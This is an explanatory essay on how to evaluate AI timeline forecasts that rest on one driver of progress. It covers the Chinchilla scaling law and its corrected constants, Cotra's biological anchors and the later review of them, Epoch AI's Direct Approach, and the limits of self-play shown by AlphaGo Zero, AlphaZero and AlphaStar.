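# How to judge AI timeline forecasts that rest on a single driver of progress

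## What a single-driver forecast claims

An AI timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, called the forecast's *milestone*. One forecaster's milestone is AI that does most paid work as well as people do, while another's is AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s, and governments, companies and funders now consider them when they plan.

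Many forecasters date a milestone by picking one cause of progress, showing that it has worked steadily so far, and extrapolating its effect until the milestone is reached. A *driver* is a cause used in this way, such as more computing power for training. A *single-driver forecast* is a dated prediction that rests mainly on one driver continuing to work. The usual objection is that there is a *bottleneck*, something the milestone needs that the driver does not supply and that grows more slowly than the driver's effect. Something the milestone needs can be scarce today without being a bottleneck if its supply is catching up.

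### Training, compute and three drivers

Today's leading AI systems are *models*, which are large collections of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Training* adjusts those numbers until the outputs improve. *Compute* is the amount of calculation this takes, usually counted in arithmetic operations, and a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A language model's training begins with *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge amount of human writing. *Reinforcement learning* usually comes later. The model makes attempts, and a reward signal makes the successful kind of attempt more likely next time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might develop past human level, written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that the stages after general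 pretraining have started to match and overtake it in compute.

Training compute has the longest data record of any driver. A *scaling law*, a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute, lets a forecaster estimate how much a larger training run will reduce that error. Forecasters often use *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted to count more efficient algorithms as extra compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much calculation per dollar, spending on them grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

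The second driver is *self-play*, training a system on games or tasks against copies of itself, with the outcome as the training signal. DeepMind's AlphaZero used it to reach superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. The third is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains a model by rewarding answers that an automatic check confirms. RLVR needs *checkable tasks*, whose results a program or proof checker can mark right or wrong quickly and with little compute. An *ungrounded domain* is a field with no quick automatic test for separating good work from bad. One measure of progress, whatever the driver, is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts.

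### Other ways to arrive at a date

*Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a study by the US National Research Council, groups forecasting methods into four categories: judgment, extrapolation of trends, models of cause and effect, and scenarios. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find much the same kinds of method used to forecast *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Their review, for the US policy institute RAND, covers a literature published largely on blogs and forums. They did not search that literature systematically, and language models drafted most of the prose, with people directing and checking the work, so the review is more useful for identifying the methods than for judging them.

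An expert survey collects dates but not the reasons behind them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, it was 2116. These milestones sound nearly alike, and the dates alone do not show why they are 69 years apart. Forecasting platforms, which pool many people's predictions, react faster but also do not show the reasoning. The median AGI date on one of them, Metaculus, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

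A forecaster can draw a trend line by plotting past benchmark scores against time and extending the curve, without any opinion about what causes progress. Other forecasts use models with several drivers. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, hardware costs, training efficiency and the share of research that AI can do feed back on one another. GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, links AI capability to economic growth. Scenario writers trace one possible course of events in detail.

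A single-driver forecast falls between a trend line and a several-driver model because it attributes progress to exactly one cause. The purest examples are the old hardware arguments of Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the brain's computing capacity. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* takes a similar but much more careful approach. Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative system would need, using biological quantities such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and then projected when that much would be available. Her median forecast was around 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in a 2022 update.

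It can be hard to tell whether a forecast has a single driver, since effective compute is itself the product of three trends. A workable test is to remove the driver from the argument and see whether the date still has much support. If it doesn't, the forecast rests on a single driver, however many other factors the text discusses.

### The five premises

To get from a driver to a date, a forecaster needs five things to be true:

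- *Regularity*: the driver reliably moves a measured quantity.
- *Supply*: the driver's inputs keep growing.
- *Reach*: the gains extend to the tasks the milestone needs.
- *Sufficiency*: no bottleneck binds.
- *Dating*: a known level of the measured quantity marks the milestone.

An invented example from outside AI shows how these differ. Suppose that research on battery chemistry has raised energy density, the energy a battery stores per kilogram, by 7% a year. At that rate, density doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.07 years, or a little over ten. Someone reasons that batteries with twice the energy density could power an airliner, and predicts electric airliners in passenger service in ten years.

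The 7% may be an average over two decades in which chemists twice found a better electrode material and otherwise made small refinements. If so, progress was irregular, and the future rate depends on whether chemists make a third such discovery. At 5% a year, doubling takes fourteen years, and at 3% it takes more than twenty-three.

Now suppose a given research effort still yields the gain it always did, but each further 7% requires a quarter more effort than the last. After ten years, the annual cost is about nine times today's. If funders stop paying, density stalls because there is too little research effort, even though the relation between effort and density is still as the forecaster described it.

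Reach is about whether a measured gain carries over to the job itself. Laboratories might measure a battery's energy density while draining its cells slowly, but an airliner needs a surge of power at take-off, and under that load the same cells might have improved by only 2% a year. The published curve would be accurate for slow draining but wouldn't show how much the cells had improved for take-off.

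Suppose the cells' energy density also doubles under flight conditions. The aircraft carries the cells in a pack with cooling, wiring and a fireproof casing. If those other parts make up 40% of the pack's weight and never get lighter, doubling the cells' density cuts a 100-kilogram pack to 70 kilograms for the same stored energy. The density of the whole pack then rises by 43%, not 100%, so better cells alone are not sufficient to double it. If the casing got lighter as fast as the cells did, it would still be necessary but would not be a bottleneck. What counts as a bottleneck also depends on the milestone. Safety certification can delay passenger service for years without delaying the first test flight. Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, separating when a capability first exists from when it is widely deployed, and both from its effects on society.

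The remaining step is dating, which requires a reason for assuming that an airliner needs twice today's density. If it needs three times today's density, the date moves from ten years away to sixteen, and if it needs four times, to twenty and a half. If one and a half times is enough, the forecast date is four years too late. An error in this one number can make the date wrong even if everything else in the argument is right.

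So each premise can fail independently, and a failure does not always mean delay. Research might speed up, a lighter airframe might lower the density required, or hydrogen fuel cells might power electric airliners without batteries. When a premise fails, the forecaster loses the grounds for that date, but concluding that the milestone will come later requires a further argument.

The same caution applies when sceptics multiply the probabilities of the premises. If someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. Sarma and colleagues report a version of this complaint about detailed AI scenarios, that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole, along with the reply that spelling out the steps forces critics to name the one they reject. Both points are fair. But the milestone may also arrive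 on time by another route, so 33% is only the chance that the argument works as stated.

The same division appears in what Sarma and colleagues call arguably the central disagreement in AI. People dispute whether the present trajectory will continue, which is a question of regularity and supply, and whether it leads to the right destination, which is a question of reach and sufficiency. The reviewers rate trends in compute as a highly robust signal, the continuation of scaling laws as a medium one, and specific predicted dates as a weak one. They also note that compute is necessary for capability but not sufficient. Their ratings concern how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate the forecasts will be, but the five premises would also lead one to expect less confidence in the date than in the input.

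AI forecasts have one advantage over the battery forecast. When the measured quantity grows tenfold a year, misjudging the required level by a factor of ten shifts the forecast date by only one year, compared with thirty-four years for batteries. This matters because some compute forecasts rely on estimates of the brain's computing capacity, which differ by orders of magnitude. The advantage lasts only as long as the growth does, so a forecast with a fast driver depends less on the exact level required and more on whether the supply of inputs can sustain the growth. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, if spending on chips levelled off, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, and a tenfold error would shift the date by eighteen months. With better chips alone, it would shift the date by nearly six years.

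### Why reason from a cause

A forecast that names a cause can be tested before its target date. If training compute drives a model's performance, researchers can train a series of small models, predict the result for a larger one, and compare the prediction with the actual result. A trend in scores over time cannot be tested this way. Forecasters who name a cause also know what to monitor. The National Research Council cautions that extrapolation gets harder when the forces behind a trend change substantially. Forecasters can notice such a change only if they know what those forces are.

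There is some direct evidence that this helps. In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) labelled 104 annual economic and demographic series by the direction in which their known causes pushed. Using the labels in a forecasting procedure cut the median error by about 4% one year ahead and 12% six years ahead, though the labels brought no real gain where the causes were unclear. The largest gain came from not projecting the recent trend when it ran against the known causes. In 20 such series (drawn from a slightly larger sample), the median error six years ahead was 40% lower for a forecast of no change than for a standard method that projected the trend. The standard method treats trends as self-sustaining, but Armstrong and Collopy found no series that behaved this way among the 79 with clear causes.

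These are modest gains on population and business statistics over six years, so they lend only general support to anyone forecasting machine abilities. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy's *Rule-Based Forecasting* reports that knowledge of the field helps most when that knowledge is good, the trend is strong and the horizon is long, and that otherwise it neither helps nor harms. AI progress shows a strong trend, and forecasts of it often have a long horizon. Forecasters and sceptics disagree about whether anyone knows the causes well enough.

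A good causal account of one part can be mistaken for an account of the whole. If careful work finds that battery density grows 7% a year, give or take 0.2 points, then density doubles in 10.0 to 10.5 years, and a forecast of electric airliners in that time seems as precise as a measurement. But the margin reflects only how regular the trend is. It omits the uncertainty about whether an airliner needs twice or four times today's density, a difference of about a decade. The parts of a machine also seldom improve at the same pace. The National Research Council gives the example of the desktop computer, whose processors, disks, printers and network links all got better at different rates.

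Sceptics can make the same mistake about an obstacle. A thorough study of why battery casings are heavy does not show how fast they will get lighter, or whether designers can do without them.

Splitting the forecast into components is the remedy with some evidence behind it. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split 12 complicated time series, including airline accidents and personal computer sales, into components with different causes and forecast each one separately. The error fell by more than half in the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions for the method, and hardly changed in the other three.

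Splitting an AI forecast into its components is harder, because some components have better data than others. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to systems that outperform large organisations of experts: more scale, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. They note that forecasters have past data to fit a model to only for scale. The focus on compute in AI forecasting therefore reflects what data are available as well as any judgement about what matters most.

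## Scaling laws and the dates drawn from them

Forecasters extrapolate compute because it has an unusually regular effect on a language model's *loss*, which is the model's average error at predicting text. Developers break text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero, and a loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%.

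### How loss falls with scale

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with as few as 768 *parameters* (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and as many as 1.5 billion. The loss, a measure of prediction error, followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute cut it by about 11%. The compute relation held over a 100-million-fold range, and the depth and width of the network hardly mattered. They advised developers to spend additional compute mainly on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should build a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

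Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their advice differed from that of Kaplan and colleagues partly because of the learning rate, the size of the adjustment at each training step, which developers normally shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule for every run, so the loss they measured partway through, while the adjustments were still large, was higher than a short run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this biased the earlier advice towards larger models. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

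Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the loss added by using a finite model, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

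The team tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty is then 0.083 and the data penalty 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, or 5.9 × 10^23. If a developer uses ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly, N and D each grow by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to about 1.86. Another tenfold increase brings it to 1.81. Each step removes a little under a third of the remaining loss above E, so the absolute gains get smaller.

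If the developer spends the whole tenfold increase on a bigger model and reuses the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula predicts that the loss will fall only to 1.89. Even an infinitely large model could not get below 1.85 on that much text, so forecasts of this kind depend heavily on how much training text is available.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the constants against 240 data points recovered from the colours of a published graph. The published constants fitted those points badly for two reasons. They had been rounded, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. This also explains the published error margins, which were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

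The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With them, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 with ten times the compute. They also imply an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, whereas the published constants implied about 70. So the replication strengthened the case for the formula but changed its predictions far outside the data. With a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the published constants give a loss of 1.81, slightly below the 1.82 that an ideal predictor would have under the corrected constants.

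### Loss and ability

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.86 raises the typical probability of the right token from 14.4% to 15.5%. This small improvement compounds, making a passage of 100 tokens about 1,300 times more probable. Neither figure shows whether the model can now do long division or find the fault in a contract.

Chinchilla and Gopher, an older DeepMind model, make an unusually clean comparison because they were trained with the same compute, but Gopher had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the training text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On another collection of 62 tasks, its average was nearly 11 points higher, but it did worse on four of them, including mathematical induction. The two models'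 generated text was about equally toxic. Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the MMLU result with predictions from 73 competitive forecasters, whose average forecast for the best score was 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast in March 2022. Even with a formula that predicted loss well, the forecasters would have needed more information to predict the MMLU score.

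Some gains look sudden as well as uneven. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models. Their examples included arithmetic problems on which models scored near zero across a wide range of sizes and then improved steeply. If abilities usually appear this way, a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear.

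Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time, independently, gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 80% per token it gets 11% of answers right, at 90% it gets 35%, and at 95% it gets 60%. Steady gains per token therefore appear as a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb. When the three researchers rescored arithmetic answers by how many digits were wrong, much of the suddenness disappeared.

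This is a good reply to the claim that abilities appear from nowhere, and it gives forecasters a reason to use scores that give partial credit. It helps less with dating a milestone, because people mostly need answers that are entirely right. A program with one wrong line in twenty may not run at all. To predict when a model will be useful, a forecaster still needs to know how small gains combine into a finished task, which the loss formula doesn't describe.

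Pooling many tests is a partial remedy. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve, staying near zero while the tasks are too hard, then rising, then flattening near the top. The best models' position on the scale rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, although the method used no information about dates or compute. Scores on single benchmarks can therefore jump and saturate while overall ability climbs steadily. But the units have no natural meaning, so a forecaster needs other evidence to decide where on the scale a model could replace a scientist.

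### Biological anchors

The earliest compute forecasters based the compute needed for human-level AI on the brain's operating speed. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s around 2000. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra instead used the compute needed for *training*, and asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with an effect on the world at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's.

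Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so the report used six biological reference points, or anchors (listed in Epoch AI's guide to the report), and gave each a weight. Three of them assume a neural network with about the processing power of a brain. These three differ in the *effective horizon*, which is how much experience the developer needs before seeing whether a change improved the model, measured by the time a person would take to go through that experience.

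| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
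| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that every anchor was too low.

Under the growth assumptions, spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, also up to a limit. Total compute adjusted for this algorithmic progress is called effective compute.

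Those rates multiply to growth of about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 operations to train, so the medium-horizon anchor was 11.5 orders of magnitude away. At 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, growth would close that gap in 29 years, in 2049. The full calculation, which included ceilings, faster spending growth before 2025 and all six anchors, gave almost the same date, a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. It gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

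### What the review of the forecast found

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examined Cotra's forecast in 2026, drawing on John Crox's 2025 report card for Tom Davidson's successor model. Cotra was nearly right about spending and the price of compute. She didn't account for developers also letting training runs last longer, which pushed her forecast modestly later. Her large error was assuming that better algorithms would make compute about 30% more productive each year, when the estimate for 2020 to 2025 is about 200% a year.

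In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while the review puts Cotra's expectation at 3.6-fold. That expectation is above the 2.5-fold long-run rate, presumably because Cotra expected a burst of spending before 2025. On these figures, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between actual and expected growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

The mistake arose because Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition and then assumed slower progress than it had found. The study measured how much less compute researchers needed each year to match a 2012 system. The requirement had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra adjusted this down, reasoning that researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark more easily than to a transformative model. Later work showed that measured algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the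 difficulty of the task, and that it is faster at the frontier than on a problem where researchers have already found the easy efficiency gains. Even 68% a year would have been far too low. Cotra had written that this part of the model had received the least time.

Davidson's model, which adds AI's own contribution to research, originally gave 2043. Using the measured growth rates, Crox got 2030. The review argues that Cotra's model, corrected in the same way, would have matched the forecasts common in early 2026, which were roughly two decades earlier than its original median. Cotra had given dates that early less than a 10% chance.

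In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, a reader objected that the error might not have been isolated. If Cotra had started with the right figure for algorithmic progress, perhaps some other input would have changed until the date sounded respectable again. The reply was that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, which left little freedom to choose. The objector answered that Cotra's 2022 update contained about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of them simply a higher rate for algorithms, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date all along. That seems right, and one of the changes was to the milestone itself, from AI that does nearly all remote work to AI that does most AI research. The changes show how much freedom the method leaves the forecaster, though they don't establish a motive.

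Sceptics of the original report had mixed success. The blogger Nostalgebraist correctly identified its fault, complaining that an elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported numbers and mentioning the algorithm estimate in passing. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, but the review finds that this had not happened by early 2026. Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before 2050 through either existing methods or new ones, and in the review's judgement this argument has held up better than the forecast it criticised. Cotra's later forecasts have erred in the same direction as the original report. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reported that predictions about software engineering made on 14 January for the whole of 2026 already felt much too conservative the following month.

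### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) tried to derive the threshold from the scaling law instead of the brain. It estimates how low the loss must go before a judge can no longer tell the model's writing from an expert's. An outside assessment, *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), identifies the central assumption that an AI's work being indistinguishable from an expert's is sufficient evidence that the AI has the expert's ability, though not necessary for it.

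The gap between the model's loss and an ideal predictor's, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge. The judge needs evidence totaling ln 9, or about 2.2, to go from even odds to 90% confidence. Chinchilla's gap is 0.25 on the published constants, so a perfect judge would identify it after about nine tokens.

Epoch AI assumed that a human judge needs about 53 times as many tokens as a perfect one to tell a model's text from a person's. That figure came from an internal poll and has a wide range around it. Epoch AI then required the model to pass for human over roughly the length of a scientific paper, reasoning that AI able to write real science would transform the economy. Its 80% range for that length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The geometric midpoint is about 21,000 tokens for a human judge, or 400 for a perfect one. The gap must then shrink to 2.2/400, or 0.0055,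 which is about 1/45 of Chinchilla's.

With the published constants, that takes about 11 orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla had, or around 10^35 operations. Epoch AI treats this kind of figure as a soft upper bound, because there may be a way to automate science that needs less compute than imitating scientists. It therefore moved the whole distribution two sevenths of the way, in orders of magnitude, toward 10^25 operations, the size of the largest training run at the time. This lowers a requirement of 10^35 to roughly 10^32.

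The rest resembles Cotra's calculation with newer data. Spending on the largest run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows about 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year until it reaches a ceiling between 0.01% and 1.5% of world output. Algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year in the baseline, which comes from computer vision, and a factor based on a poll adjusts that rate for other kinds of model. Chips improve in line with their historical trend, with an allowance for specialised designs. The model gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 10% chance after 2084. Epoch AI presents this as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, and says it is not the staff's overall view.

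Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, varied the assumptions in a version of the model whose median was 2033. The median moved to 2076 when the group assumed that human judges need only two to five times as much text as a perfect judge, and to 2057 when it required the AI to pass for human across ten times as much text. Changes in the other direction brought the median no earlier than 2025. All these runs used the same loss formula and the same trends in chips and spending, so the spread of about 50 years came from two assumptions, about readers and documents, that nobody had measured well.

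### Whether pretraining still pays

Since both forecasts were made, the kind of scaling they relied on has become less central. In late 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead, and in February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many users found disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported growing doubts about scaling inside AI companies, but argued that the race to scale up pretraining was not over. Later in 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* inferred that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model. If so, OpenAI seems to have judged that it would gain less from more pretraining than from more reinforcement learning.

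None of this shows that the scaling law failed. At Chinchilla's scale, the law predicts that ten times the compute will lower loss by only 0.05 to 0.07, and by less at larger scales, so an expensive model can match the prediction exactly and still disappoint its buyers. GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run did bring a gain. The model scores 2.09 on the common scale that Ho and colleagues built, clearly above the 1.77 of OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. But OpenAI had already achieved a bigger gain with o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length and released about three months before GPT-4.5. That model scores 2.28 at its high setting.

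Running costs also discourage very large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches 20 tokens per parameter as a rule of thumb, but notes that this ratio minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users train smaller models on far more text, because small models are cheaper to run. A decision not to release the largest possible model can therefore reflect the cost of serving it, and is weak evidence about whether scale improves performance. Outsiders cannot check directly whether it does, since the leading companies seldom publish the loss, size or data of their best models.

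Astral Codex Ten concludes that the scaling laws have mostly held, with one bend in the trend around 2024, when developers began giving models more compute to answer questions. This complicates forecasts because part of the continued progress came from a driver that Cotra and Epoch AI had not modelled. A forecaster can convert the new gains into effective compute and keep the old curve. However, a forecaster who does this for every new method will always find that effective compute drives progress, because any improvement counts as more of it. The conversion is informative only if the forecaster fixes it beforehand and then checks whether the next model does as well as predicted.

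### Testing the law and testing the date

The regularity premise has passed real tests. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted part of their analysis to runs of at most 3 × 10^21 operations, and used it to choose the size of Chinchilla, a model trained with nearly 200 times that compute. Chinchilla outperformed every larger model they compared it with on almost every measure. They had only two runs at that scale to compare, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly than a pure power law predicts. Even so, very few relationships used in technology forecasting have held up over a 200-fold extrapolation.

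The Direct Approach needs an extrapolation of about 100 billion-fold. The correction to the constants barely shows within the original data, but it matters a great deal over that range. Repeating the midpoint calculation with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues lowers the requirement from about 10^35 operations to about 10^32, before any of Epoch AI's adjustments. This thousandfold difference comes from refitting the same formula to much the same experiments, and it doesn't include the far larger doubts about the judge.

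Dates based on biological anchors are even weaker. The anchors' median estimates run from 10^28 to 10^41 operations, and no experiment on existing models can show which is right. The choice of anchor affects the date less when compute grows faster. Starting from 10^23 operations in 2020 and ignoring ceilings, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches the lifetime anchor in 2029, the medium-horizon anchor in 2041 and the evolution anchor in 2052. At 10.7-fold a year, the dates are 2025, 2031 and 2037. This shrinks the gap between the lowest and highest anchors from 23 years to about 13, but spending that grew 2.5-fold a year until 2037 would multiply almost six million times.

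Leading developers passed the lifetime anchor around 2025 by the faster calculation, but AI had no impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution that year. This counts against the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5%. The others remain untested. The error the review found was in the growth of effective compute, which is part of the supply premise, and analysts could measure it within five years. They won't be able to detect an error in the anchors until the milestone arrives or developers have used well over the compute that was supposed to produce it.

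## Self-play and why its success in games was hard to extend

With self-play, a system can avoid depending on human text because it trains on its own games, which get harder as it gets stronger. Self-play worked in Go and chess under conditions that few other tasks meet.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and used no human games. It combines a neural network with a *tree search*, a procedure that explores possible continuations of a game. Training repeats five steps:

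1. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move. It also estimates, on a scale from −1 to 1, how the game will end for the player about to move.
2. The search looks ahead from that position 1,600 times. Each time, it follows moves that have led to good positions so far or that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. The network evaluates each new position the search reaches.
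3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each option. The same process then chooses the other side's reply.
4. When the game ends, the winner scores +1 and the loser −1.
5. Training adjusts the network to match the search's preferences and the actual result more closely. The new network then guides the next round of searches.

Training minimises (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large parameters, where p is the network's move probabilities, v its estimate of the result, π the search's share of visits to each move and z the final score. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B only 10%, but the search finds that A loses quickly and spends 900 of its 1,600 visits on B. The training target for B is then 56%. The search usually picks stronger moves than the network would alone, so the network keeps learning from a slightly better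 player.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but started from human games and hand-designed features, was rated 4,858 and lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero. Without search, the larger network was rated only 3,055.

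In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed the method's Go-specific features and applied it to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. This version, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. But 5,000 specialised chips generated its practice games during that time, and one chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

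In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report that training the program for its final evaluation took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

### What Go and chess supplied

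The AlphaGo Zero team thought its method applied most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see the whole position. The program had the exact rules and used them in its search to work out the position after each move, but nobody can write down such rules for a business negotiation.

The simulator was also fast, producing 29 million games in the 40-day run, or more than eight a second. Running 29 million laboratory trials one after another, at a day each, would take about 79,000 years.

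A program could determine the result of every game from the final board. Even in Go this took some care, because human scoring rules are ambiguous if play stops before the players have settled their territories. The team therefore trained with a scoring rule that works for any final position.

Finally, the games had two players with exactly opposed interests. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in such games, sound self-play algorithms converge on a *minimax* strategy, which does as well as possible against the most damaging opponent. If the game is balanced, a player using this strategy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to pick at random, with each move equally likely. A program can learn such a strategy without ever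 playing a human, because no human habit can make it lose on average.

That protection disappears when players need to cooperate. Suppose two copies of a program learn to pass each other on a narrow road, and both score if they don't collide. They might settle on keeping left, which would fail in France, where people drive on the right. More practice between the copies won't help, since their games contain no information about French drivers. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case, because agents that had to invent a way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

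### StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy

Simple self-play can fail even when the players' interests are opposed. If a rock-paper-scissors program trains only to beat its latest version, it cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. StarCraft II, a war game in which players build armies in real time, has many such cycles. It also has about 10^26 possible actions at each step. A player that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first when it switches to aircraft, so random exploration is unlikely to find a good air strategy.

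*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar to imitate recordings of human games. Imitation alone put the program above 84% of ranked players. The team then trained 12 agents for 44 days in a league, where some agents specialised in finding the others' weaknesses. They also penalised agents for departing from the human-trained policy. The final version ranked above 99.8% of players. Self-play raised the program from good amateur to grandmaster level, but it started from human strategies.

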